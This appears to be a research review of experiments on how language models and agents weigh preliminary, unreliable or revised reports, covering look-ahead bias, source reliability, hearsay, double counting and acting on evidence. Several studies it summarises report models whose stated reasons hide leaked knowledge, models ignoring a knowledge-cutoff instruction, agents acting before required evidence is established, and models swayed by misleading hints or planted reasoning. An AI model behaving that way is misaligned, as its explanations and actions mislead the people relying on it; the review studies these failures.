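Gradient boosting kept its advantage at the two longer horizons with only real-time data, but that advantage is uncertain. Of twelve comparisons between a machine-learning method and the Phillips curve on real-time data, only one was significant even at the 10 percent level, about as many as chance would produce. Agyekum and Obese also found no credible significant difference between accuracy on real-time data and accuracy on revised data for any method, partly because consumer price inflation, both the target and a main input, is hardly revised.

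However, the methods seemed to use different inputs. A random forest, another method built from decision trees, relied on PCE inflation about twenty times as heavily when it learned from revised data as when it learned from real-time data. Agyekum and Obese suggest that the real-time version had learned to discount PCE inflation because its first releases are unreliable. But the data behind this result look wrong, so it is probably not a good example of a machine learning the right weight from experience.

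Agyekum and Obese report that revisions to yearly PCE inflation had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while Lubik and Titcomb found 0.49 for quarterly inflation since 2000. A change of base year most likely explains the gap. When BEA resets a price index to 100 in a later year, all its values fall. Dividing a new value by one published a year earlier on the old base therefore gives an inflation rate that is too low. For real GDP, the same mistake makes growth too high, because BEA now measures output in the higher prices of a later year. The average revisions that Agyekum and Obese report, +1.4 points for PCE inflation and −1.8 for GDP growth, have the signs this mistake would produce. If this explanation is right, the random forest may have learned to ignore a calculation error. An agent that calculates growth rates from an archive should take both values from the same vintage.

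### Look-ahead bias

A forecasting test has *look-ahead bias* if the forecaster uses information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. Researchers can prevent this with an ordinary statistical model by withholding the later data, but a language model may already have learned that data in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that the training text often contains both a news story and articles about what happened next, so the model learns the two together.

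Past releases are hard to use for testing whether a model discounts preliminary figures, because the revisions may be in its training data. Suppose a researcher shows a model the first payroll figure for March 2020, a loss of 701,000 jobs, and the model predicts a revision to about 1.4 million. It might have reasoned that firms that had just closed would not have answered the survey, or it might have recalled the revision from its training data.

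Researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, describes a simple way to check whether the model obeys. One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, lists the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures, and asks for a forecast one year ahead. A second prompt lists the same figures but gives the date as 15 February 2030. Both tell the model not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002. A model that obeyed would have no reason to answer the two prompts differently.

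The researchers collected 100 answers to each prompt for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, separately for interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. All three models tested (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed for all three variables. In November 2008, growth was 0.8 percent, inflation 3.7 percent and the interest rate 1 percent. The models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession when given the real date, but put more emphasis on inflation and gave higher forecasts when the date was changed to 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its gloomier forecasts without mentioning any event of the period, so someone reading only its explanations would not have suspected a leak.

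A model could also fail because it reacts to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different future dates, for which the models could not have memorized outcomes. These forecasts mostly differed much less than those for real and fake dates, although a few of Qwen3's differed about as much. A model might also have treated the forecast date, rather than the date three years earlier, as the limit on its knowledge.

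Their second test removes that ambiguity by making the two dates the same, and all three models failed it too. Qwen3's forecast from August 2008 even mentioned the fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009. But a model can also fail this test because of what the authors call *context bias*. Its training data contains far more about the economy of 2008 than the prompt does, and it will lack such background for events after its training. Either bias can make a model look more accurate on past data than it will be in use.

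The more thorough remedy is to train a separate model for each period, using only text from before that period. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this and finds that models trained on later text appear better at predicting from old headlines. So far, these period-specific models are much smaller than the leading models.

### Knowing about revisions and acting on them

The mixed-up data vintages in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory would matter little to an agent that has the 4 December jobs report open. BLS states in the report which figures are preliminary and which it has revised, so the agent only has to read those labels and take them into account.

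The agents in the nowcasting study came closer to this situation, because they searched for current data and had instructions to use the latest revision. GPT-5 stated the vintage of its data in 12.1 percent of the 7,078 short explanations it gave for its nowcasts in a later period. It may have used the right vintage more often without stating it.

Zhao and colleagues also let GPT-5 keep estimating for five days after some releases. Its estimate of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 had been between 2.1 and 2.3 percent, and it settled on the published 2.0 within a day of the release. The prompt defined the target as the first published figure, so 2.0 was the right answer even for an agent that expected BEA to revise it. The change therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 fully trusted the first release.

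To measure how much weight the agent gave the preliminary figure, the researchers would have had to ask it to predict the revised one. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) proposes such a forecast, with separate uncertainty for the first release and for its later revision. But the forecast would reveal only what the agent believes, so the wholesaler's agent could correctly judge the uncertainty in a first payroll estimate and still cut the spring order as soon as it received one of −6,000.

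## Experiments on how much weight models give a report

A researcher can test whether a language model discounts unreliable reports by asking it for an estimate, showing it a report, and asking again, then repeating this with the same report from a different source. If the model changes its estimate as much for an unreliable source as for a reliable one, it isn't taking reliability into account. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026, and their results appear to conflict.

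None of these experiments tested preliminary reports. They varied how reliable the source was, which is only a proxy for preliminary status. BLS is about as reliable as any source of economic data, so an agent that judged reports only by their source would accept the −6,000 jobs figure almost completely, despite its standard error of 82,000. A first release can also be certain to change and still deserve full weight, if its revisions are pure news. And an unreliable website seldom publishes a more accurate figure a month later. The experiments do test an ability that both problems require, which is to update less on a report that is likely to contain a larger error.

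### Outlets of different reliability

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what share of Americans held some opinion in 1973. They then told it that a named outlet had given a figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by one-third, one-half, one, two or three. The 132 outlets differed in popularity and in reliability, which the team took from a composite of several published ratings. Reliable and unreliable outlets were equally likely to be paired with a wrong figure, so the team could separate the effect of the source from that of the claim.

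Suppose the true answer is 60. The model first answers 50, the outlet says 30, and the model changes its answer by 5, to 45. *Source discernment* is the rank correlation between the size of such changes and the reliability of the outlet, and it is zero if reliability makes no difference. *Truth discernment* is the rank correlation between the size of the change and the improvement in accuracy from the first answer to the outlet's figure. Here the first answer was off by 10 and the outlet's figure by 30, so the improvement is −20 and the model should hardly have changed its answer. *Correct defense* is how often a model keeps a correct answer when an outlet contradicts it.

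The team ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Across all models, the moves correlated very weakly with an outlet's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). Models that started with a wrong answer moved away from the truth about as often as toward it.

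Source discernment is an imprecise measure because it uses the size of the move rather than the share of the gap closed. A question whose answer is in the millions produces bigger moves than one about a percentage, whatever the source, so even an agent that weighed every outlet perfectly would score well below 1. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same figure. Counting ties as half, the more reliable outlet produced the larger move in only 51 or 52 percent of pairs, where chance is 50. Ties pull this score toward 50, and the models left their answer unchanged in nearly half of all trials, but a strong preference for reliable outlets would still have shown up.

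Truth discernment matters less for preliminary information, because an agent can show it only if it already knows enough to recognize a bad figure. Nobody who read the −6,000 on 4 December knew the later value. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer.

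A model might ignore reliability because it doesn't know which outlets are reliable, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and told them to move further toward the outlet's figure the higher they rated it. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outlets' actual scores. The moves had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but only 0.089 with the actual scores. Both problems therefore seem to be present. The models may also have used their ratings less than the 0.46 correlation implies, because they rated each outlet after reading its figure, and an absurd figure could have lowered both the rating and the move.

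This prompt still improved source discernment, as did one that described the task as Bayesian updating. But the Bayesian prompt made the models move too far in general, and they gave up more of their correct answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of truth discernment, and asking a model to check its original answer first helped it keep correct ones.

The models had only the user's word for what the outlet had said, so a model that distrusted all such hearsay would score low without misjudging any outlet. To address this objection, the team told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had found the figure in a web search. Source discernment did not change detectably.

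Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. GPT-4o did score about twice as high on source discernment as GPT-4o mini or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

### What users say they want

The same team asked 299 American chatbot users to rate their agreement with the principles behind these measures from 1 to 9. The sample matched the US population in age and sex. The figures for source reliability come from the 144 people in a second round, because the wording of that example was flawed in the first.

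| Principle | Average agreement | Above the midpoint | Would trust a chatbot less if it broke the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move more for a more reliable source | 8.09 | 96% | 83% |
| Move more when the source's claim is closer to the truth | 7.90 | 93% | 88% |
| Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 7.62 | 84% | 74% |

These principles are easy to agree with, and the survey did not cover how far a chatbot should shift its view. The third is also hard to apply because a chatbot doesn't know which answer is correct, as respondents did in the survey's example. A chatbot that always assumed it was right would ignore every revision. The survey also did not cover preliminary reports, so it is unclear how much users want a chatbot to hold back on breaking news.

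### Sources with a stated accuracy

A model can give a news outlet's report the wrong weight because it is mistaken about the outlet's reputation. Other experiments avoid this problem by telling the model how often the source is right. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor, and stated the predictor's accuracy in the prompt.

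Suppose that the predictor names the right option with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If C is right, it names C with probability *r*. If another option is right, it names C with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The hint should therefore multiply the odds of C by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). Guo and colleagues use the logarithm:

shift in log-odds = log(3*r*/(1 − *r*))

A model that starts with all four options equally likely should end with a probability for C equal to the declared accuracy. At 25 percent, the accuracy of blind guessing, the shift toward C is zero. Below that it is negative, because a predictor less accurate than guessing gives the model a reason to avoid C.

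As the declared accuracy rises from 5 to 95 percent, the correct shift rises by 5.89, which should make the odds of the hinted option about 360 times as high. The shift rose by only 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B, which makes the odds about 4.3 and 1.5 times as high. Both models moved toward the hint even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25 percent or zero. A hint that "the answer is not (X)" sharply lowered the odds of that option, but the models did not treat a recommendation from a source that is always wrong as meaning the same thing. Models that react this weakly to accuracy give bad sources too much weight and may also give good ones too little.

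Verbal warnings helped only partly. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the hinted option by about half. When Guo and colleagues placed a hint inside a mock web page and added a warning not to trust it, the models' answers still shifted toward the hint, but less. Hints from the user's dog raised the odds at least sevenfold in these two models, about as much as hints from a friend. In one case, Qwen's reasoning included the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The paper suggests that models may follow hints because training rewards them for it.

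These models are very small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues chose them because the experiment needed up to 500 answers to each question under each condition. They leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

Shapira and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to it. When the prompt included the percentage of earlier questions that the claim's source had answered correctly, all four models switched more often as that percentage rose. When the user and an apparently more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually followed the source.

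These findings conflict less than they seem to. Guo's small models also moved more as the declared accuracy rose, though far too little. Shapira and colleagues deliberately set no rule for how far a model should move, so the leading models could also be reacting too little, or too much. Some of the switching may have been sensible. If a question has ten options, a source that is right half the time should multiply the odds of its answer by nine, which is enough to justify switching if the model was only fairly sure of its own answer.

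A further test by the same team shows both errors. The model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and on those the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of suggestions from the user, and Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent. When a credible source made the same suggestions, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Since half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46 percent of the good corrections from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96 percent of the bad ones. A test that measured only resistance to false claims would have favored Opus 5 and missed the good corrections it rejected.

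Instructions not to defer to the user had a similar drawback. They made models less likely to adopt suggestions from credible sources as well as from the user, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models). When the team took two small open models and set to zero 1,000 parameters that supported deference to the user, the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Telling an agent to be sceptical of early reports could likewise make it ignore true ones.

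In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models treat a source's estimate before and after new evidence arrives. Their prompts described a coin of unknown bias and gave a source's estimate of the chance of heads. The source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95 or 55 percent of the time. An ideal reasoner who is unsure how reliable the source is would discount its estimate from the start and drop it once enough tosses contradicted it. Of six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B did both, which shows that a model of moderate size can discount a report without ignoring it.

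### Facts and hearsay

Most reports come without a stated accuracy, so an agent has to judge them partly by their wording. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared how much models change their probability estimates when they learn something as a fact and when they hear it from an unnamed person. Each item describes an everyday scene and makes a statement that might be true of it. For instance, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. The models estimated the probability of the statement with and without this extra information, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

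Jhang tested 15 configurations (models with particular settings). Sentences presented as facts moved the probability by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points in the expected direction. In 13 configurations, the effect of hearsay was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller. The table gives the first three configurations Jhang tested.

| Model | Average movement, fact | Average movement, hearsay | Wrong direction, fact | Wrong direction, hearsay |
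|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% | 17.3% |

These models thus gave hearsay roughly 75 to 90 percent of the effect of a fact. Discounting doesn't account for all of the difference. An agent that discounts a report should move less in the same direction, but these models also moved in the wrong direction more often.

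In GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay that made the statement more likely had almost the same effect as a fact (23.3 points compared with 25.9), but hearsay that made it less likely had only about two-thirds of a fact's effect (16.5 compared with 24.7). Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended the same way, while OLMo-2 did the reverse. Jhang noticed these differences only after seeing the results, so they need a separate test.

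Jhang's design can't show whether a discount of 10 or 25 percent is right. The human annotators marked only whether each sentence made the statement more or less likely, not by how much, so there is no correct amount to compare the models' movements with. The prompt also doesn't identify the "someone", and a discount of 25 percent would be far too small for a habitual liar and perhaps too large for an eyewitness. Jhang therefore doesn't claim that the models moved too much or too little.

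The form of the question also affected how far the models moved. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's average movement for facts fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points and OLMo-2's from 20.0 to 6.3. GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by only 2.5 points. For Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2, the form of the question made more difference than the change from fact to hearsay.

### How firmly a model holds its belief

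The right weight for a new report also depends on how much evidence supports the prior belief. Li and colleagues gave a model some evidence about the coin, added 16 new tosses, and calculated from the change in its answer how many tosses its prior belief was equivalent to. If that number is *n*, the weight on the new tosses is 16/(*n* + 16). If the prior belief is based on 64 tosses, the new tosses should get a weight of 0.20.

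Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave a written-out list of 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses. They gave a one-line summary of the same list as much weight as 9 to 151 tosses. The implied weight on the new tosses therefore ranged from 0.10 to 0.64, although the evidence was always the same. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on whether the question was about the next toss or the number of heads in the next hundred, which should make no difference.

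Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. Written reasoning seems to solve the problem. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and they then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among the commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also came near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

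*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that models gave too little weight to their own first answers once they received a report. A Bayesian reasoner multiplies its prior odds by the report's likelihood ratio. On arithmetic problems, the models behaved as if they had first shrunk their prior log-odds to between 20 and 65 percent of their original size. For example, if a model favours its own answer over the reported one by 9 to 1 and shrinks its log-odds to 40 percent, the report has to overcome odds of only 2.4 to 1.

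Guo and colleagues found no such shrinking in their small models, where a hint shifted the log-odds of an option by about the same amount whether the model had given it a high or low probability beforehand. The difference may come from the measurement, since Guo's team counted final answers after the models had reasoned, whereas Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of each answer directly.

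Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models use their own judgment of a report. On one set of logic problems, models correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it, but the same models adopted that answer 93 to 100 percent of the time when asked to solve the problem. An agent that can explain why a report is doubtful may therefore still answer as if the report were true.

### Copies of one report

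A wire report, which a news agency supplies to its subscribers, often appears in many outlets, much as a dozen sites quoted one dockworker in the port example. Such repetition sways models. Jhang cites an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media as sources, but reversed that preference when the less credible source's claim appeared several times.

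Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, turned this problem into 2,976 puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden state, yes or no, and two sources that each issue three reports. A single report is right 65 percent of the time. The dependence between a source's three reports ranges from 0 (independent) to 1 (exact copies). The prompt states all of this, so every puzzle has one correct probability.

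The table shows how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should get at the two intermediate levels, and how much each model gave them. The unit is the weight of one independent report.

| Dependence | Correct value | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.700 | 1.702 | 2.640 | 0.672 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.274 | 1.275 | 2.177 | 0.782 |

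Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior, and Haiku 5.5 double counted. When the three reports were exact copies, Haiku counted them as 2.9 reports instead of one. That would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 86 percent, when the evidence supports only 65 percent.

Developers sometimes tell a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, which is right when the reports are copies but discards good evidence when they are independent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 puzzles with independent reports, and their answers became less accurate. The instruction hurt Haiku with independent reports and helped it with copies. Luna followed it in only 165 of those 744 puzzles but still improved slightly. Developers should therefore test such an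 instruction on the model they use, and check that it doesn't make the agent dismiss genuine confirmation, such as that from the reporter at the port gate.

The puzzles also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out whether reports are independent. Shao's prompts state which reports share a source and how closely they depend on each other, but a news site may not mention that its account comes from the same dockworker as everyone else's.

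### Why the results differ

The models that did badly with outlets had less information than the models that did well with puzzles. Ashkinaze's models were given only an outlet's name, so they had to recall its reliability and work out what a news site's reputation implied about, say, the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. Shao's models were given every number they needed. Their better results show that leading models can do the calculation, but older models could still be poor at supplying the missing inputs.

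Model size explains some of the disagreement, but probably less than it first appears to. Guo's models are tiny, and Shao's two most accurate models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, are the more expensive ones from their companies. But those two also reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning. Li's team found no improvement with size alone, and Kawada and Kellis found that a model's number of parameters did not determine how it used evidence. Reasoning isn't enough by itself either, since Guo's models reasoned before every answer and still followed a predictor that was always wrong.

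The studies also set different standards. Ashkinaze, Jhang and Shapira test whether a better source or firmer wording moves a model further. Guo, Li and Shao compare how far the model moves with an exact answer, a much harder test. Guo's Qwen model would pass the first kind of test, since it moved further for more accurate predictors, but it fails the second by a wide margin. Only the second kind can reliably detect over-trust and over-discounting, because both are errors in how far a model moves. So far, researchers have applied it mainly to artificial tasks in which the prompt states all the relevant information.

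For the jobs figure, the wholesaler's agent can make its task resemble one of those by looking up the standard error of the first estimate and the past errors of the economists' forecasts, writing both down, and calculating the weight. In the port case, the agent has no error record to look up, so at 8:50 it has to rely on its impression of a local news site. Ashkinaze's models scored close to chance on that kind of judgment.

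## Experiments on updating and acting as reports change

The port story changed several times by noon, and the agent could have booked space at another port at any point. In most of the experiments in the previous section, researchers gave a model one batch of evidence and asked for an answer. In other experiments, they add evidence step by step, or give the model tools and record what it does with them.

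### Forecasts that follow the news

On the website Metaculus, people forecast events and revise their probabilities as news arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests whether language models revise their forecasts in the same way. The researchers took yes-or-no questions with at least 100 human forecasts and treated each new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened. They then searched the preceding week's news for the article most similar to the comment. The resulting dataset, EvolveCast, pairs questions with news items and has 1,613 such pairs. A model first rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 without the news, then again with a later date and the news item in the prompt.

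Yuan and colleagues compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast, not with what eventually happened. That standard suits preliminary information, because a forecaster who said at 8:50 that there was a 70 percent chance of a fire at the terminal may have reasoned well, even though the terminal turned out to be fine.

The six models, all open and small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), did badly. Yuan and colleagues sorted every change into up, down or still, and the models' changes matched the community's in only 22 to 35 percent of pairs, when picking a label at random would match in 33 percent. Every model was also further from the community's forecast, on average, after reading the news than before. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates were far too small.

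The test may explain part of this. A model that answers on a scale from 1 to 10 can't match the community's move from 62 to 65 percent, and the test counts it as a miss if the model leaves its answer unchanged. The community also had more information than a single headline, so a smaller change may sometimes have been right. The published error scores don't separate changes that were too small from changes in the wrong direction.

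The models got more from the news than their ratings showed. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether an item should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model matched the community in 49 percent of pairs, compared with 34 percent from its ratings. Giving the models every item since the question opened, instead of only the latest, didn't help. The two larger reasoning models did worse, and they more often answered that the forecast should move when the community's had not. Adding the community's own forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference.

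Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without a human comparison. Each model forecast the answers to 40 questions from the prediction site Manifold at four levels of evidence: none, neutral background, a short summary of facts, and further facts with analysis. The average probability the models gave the true outcome rose only from 0.52 to 0.57.

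In another version of the test, the language model that wrote the evidence knew how each question had turned out, and the average rose to 0.69. The model had been told not to reveal the outcome, and an audit found explicit hints in less than 2 percent of cases. Models can therefore look more than three times as responsive when the evidence writer knows the outcome as when it doesn't. Anyone who builds a test from old breaking news runs the same risk, because whoever chooses the 8:50 reports already knows about the warehouse.

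The rise to 0.57 doesn't show that newer models also update too little, since the blind evidence may simply have been weak. Jenkins and Cardei also warn against reading skill from the size of an update. With four levels of evidence, and a forecast that never moves away from the truth, the fitted rise per level can't exceed

0.4 × (1 − starting probability of the true outcome)

The move is 0.20 for a model that starts at 0.5, but only 0.04 for one that starts at 0.9. A test that rewarded big moves would therefore favour the model with the worse prior.

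Agents that do their own research seem to forecast better as they go, but their confidence is a poor guide to how much better. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks one agent's probabilities on 229 questions. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, fell from 0.200 at the first recorded forecast to 0.160 at the last (always answering 50 percent scores 0.25). The improvement wasn't steady, and greater confidence did not always mean a better forecast.

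EvolveCast and the Manifold test show how models add evidence. Neither deliberately withdraws a report, so they don't show whether a model would drop the dockworker's account at noon.

### True fragments, unsupported conclusions

An agent can also go wrong when every report it reads is true. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six real events, including the Germanwings crash and a hostage siege in a Sydney café. The models read true posts that did not establish the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65 percent of the rumours. In the Sydney case, for example, a model mistook a count of 13 people for the number of hostages.

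The models were often confident too. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended with the model accepting the rumour after rating its confidence in its reading of the posts at 0.8 or higher.

These rates don't apply to ordinary news, because the posts were meant to mislead and the models were older or small. But honest breaking news also has gaps, and a reader can fill them in the same way. A video of smoke and a report of a fire at the port are both accurate at 8:30, but neither establishes that the main terminal is burning.

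With majority voting, where the system accepted a rumour only if at least three of five copies of a model did, it still accepted 60 to 75 percent of rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate model that reviewed the posts and all five copies' explanations accepted 58 to 70 percent. All five copies had read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

Hu and colleagues then tried checking for direct support, using a classifier that decides whether each post, if accurate, would establish the claim or only make it plausible. For example, reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, while an official closure notice establishes it. If the posts strongly suggest a claim but none would establish it alone, the system warns the model. The model can also answer "uncertain", which it couldn't do before.

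The experiment tested this on four models with 158 rumours and 80 true claims, once with the real names and once with invented names and newly written posts. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 with the invented ones.

However, the scoring favours cautious models because it counts any refusal to accept a rumour as correct. Two-thirds of the claims were rumours, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66 percent. With the check, the four models scored 68 to 77 percent on the version with invented names, and lower on the version with real names. Much of the gain could therefore come from accepting fewer claims of every kind.

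The check also found direct support for only 39 percent of the true claims in the version with real names. It processes one post at a time, so it would miss a conclusion that depends on two, such as a plane's rapid descent inferred from altitude readings a minute apart. An agent that disbelieved every claim that drew a warning would ignore a lot of true news. The warning is more useful as a prompt to look further, for example on the port authority's page.

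### Judging an action and taking it

An agent that does look further has to know when it has seen enough to act. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark for finding where agents go wrong between looking and acting. It has 656 invented cases from fields such as customer service, finance, healthcare and smart homes, divided among five protocols. Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

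| Protocol | What the agent has to do | Cases | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Judge a proposed action on paper: allow, block or defer | 86 | 78–98% |
| V0 | Investigate, establish why no action is justified, and stop | 175 | 34–73% |
| V1 | Establish the evidence, then take one correct action | 131 | 31–61% |
| V2 | Take a chain of actions, using the results of earlier ones | 132 | 12–65% |
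| V3 | Take several actions in any order that respects their dependencies | 132 | 34–66% |

The benchmark scores the last four protocols with an *evidence ledger*, a record of every fact the agent has established, where the fact came from, and which customer, charge or document it describes. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge of $49.99. If the agent reads the amount from the first charge but refunds the second, the second charge's amount counts as unestablished, even though the two amounts are equal. The agent passes only if every required fact was in the ledger before it acted, so it can refund the right charge and still fail.

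Eight of the ten combinations of model and harness scored above 90 percent when they only had to give a verdict on paper, but none scored above 73 percent on any protocol that required it to investigate and act. Three combinations tried the same V1 cases both ways and scored at least 95 percent on paper and at most 52 percent when they had to investigate and act, so easier cases don't explain the difference. Stricter scoring partly explains it, since a paper verdict is one choice among three and an interactive run fails if any step is wrong.

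The agents failed mostly by ending their investigation too early. In V1, they acted before they had all the required evidence in 37 to 67 percent of the runs in which they acted. In V0, where they should have investigated and then held back, they stopped too early in 22 to 63 percent of runs. In V1 runs where the agents waited for the evidence, they acted correctly 93 to 100 percent of the time for nine combinations and 83 percent of the time for the tenth.

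Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from each of 43 V1 cases and reran them with three combinations. The agents still acted about half the time. In nearly all of those runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

The agents did hold back more often when the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of runs with an action fell from 23, 20 and 23 out of 43 to 6, 10 and 6. This is odd, because the claim was a reason to act. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents react more to a claim that conflicts with the records than to a gap in the records alone.

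SafeActBench has two limits as a guide to acting on preliminary information. First, its records are authoritative once the agent has read them, but an agent that has read the −6,000 figure knows what BLS published, not how many jobs employers cut. A ledger for early reports would need to record each figure's vintage as well as its source. Second, the scoring treats all consequential actions alike. In the port example, booking space with a small cancellation fee made sense at a probability of 70 percent, but a benchmark that required the port authority's confirmation first would mark the agent as acting too early.

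### Correct beliefs and worse actions

Agents may do worse in practice than on paper because they know enough but don't use it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple maze where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The study covered 3,194 decisions by only one model, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model saw the whole map at every step.

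They define the gap as

value of the best action given the agent's belief − value of the action it took

where both values are averages over the states that the agent considers possible. An agent with a mistaken belief has no gap if it acts sensibly on that belief. Okcu and colleagues estimated the beliefs from the model's internal activity and the values from its past choices. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it could reason first. These numbers are rough, because the estimated values predicted only 29 percent of the model's moves without reasoning and 45 percent with it. Guessing among the four directions would get 25 percent.

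Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning to ask six questions about its current situation, and also asked which move it preferred. The model switched its preference from a good move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases its answers to all six questions stayed correct. In three runs, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then tried to go that way.

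This experiment can't show whether larger agents behave similarly. If they do, an agent might correctly put the chance of a terminal fire at 70 percent and still pay for non-refundable space. Writing out the comparison (70 percent is below the threshold of 88) might help, since reasoning narrowed the gap in the maze. But written reasoning can also mislead an agent. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying its second-choice move was correct, the model usually switched to that move, even in most cases where it had been more than 95 percent sure of its original move.

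### Changing course after a revision

An agent that has acted on an early report may later have to repair what it did. Zhai and colleagues, who sorted actions by how far an agent can undo them, used the StreamBench benchmark to test several ways of making such repairs. In each test, an agent works through a task of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, until the user changes the instructions. In one run, the user changed the event from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for the dinner.

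The method goes back to just before the earliest costly step that conflicts with the new instructions, repairs what followed, and plans again from there. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3, with quality graded by another language model.

| Response to the new instructions | Quality (1–5) | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Know them from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Start again from the beginning | 3.17 | 11.41 |
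| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
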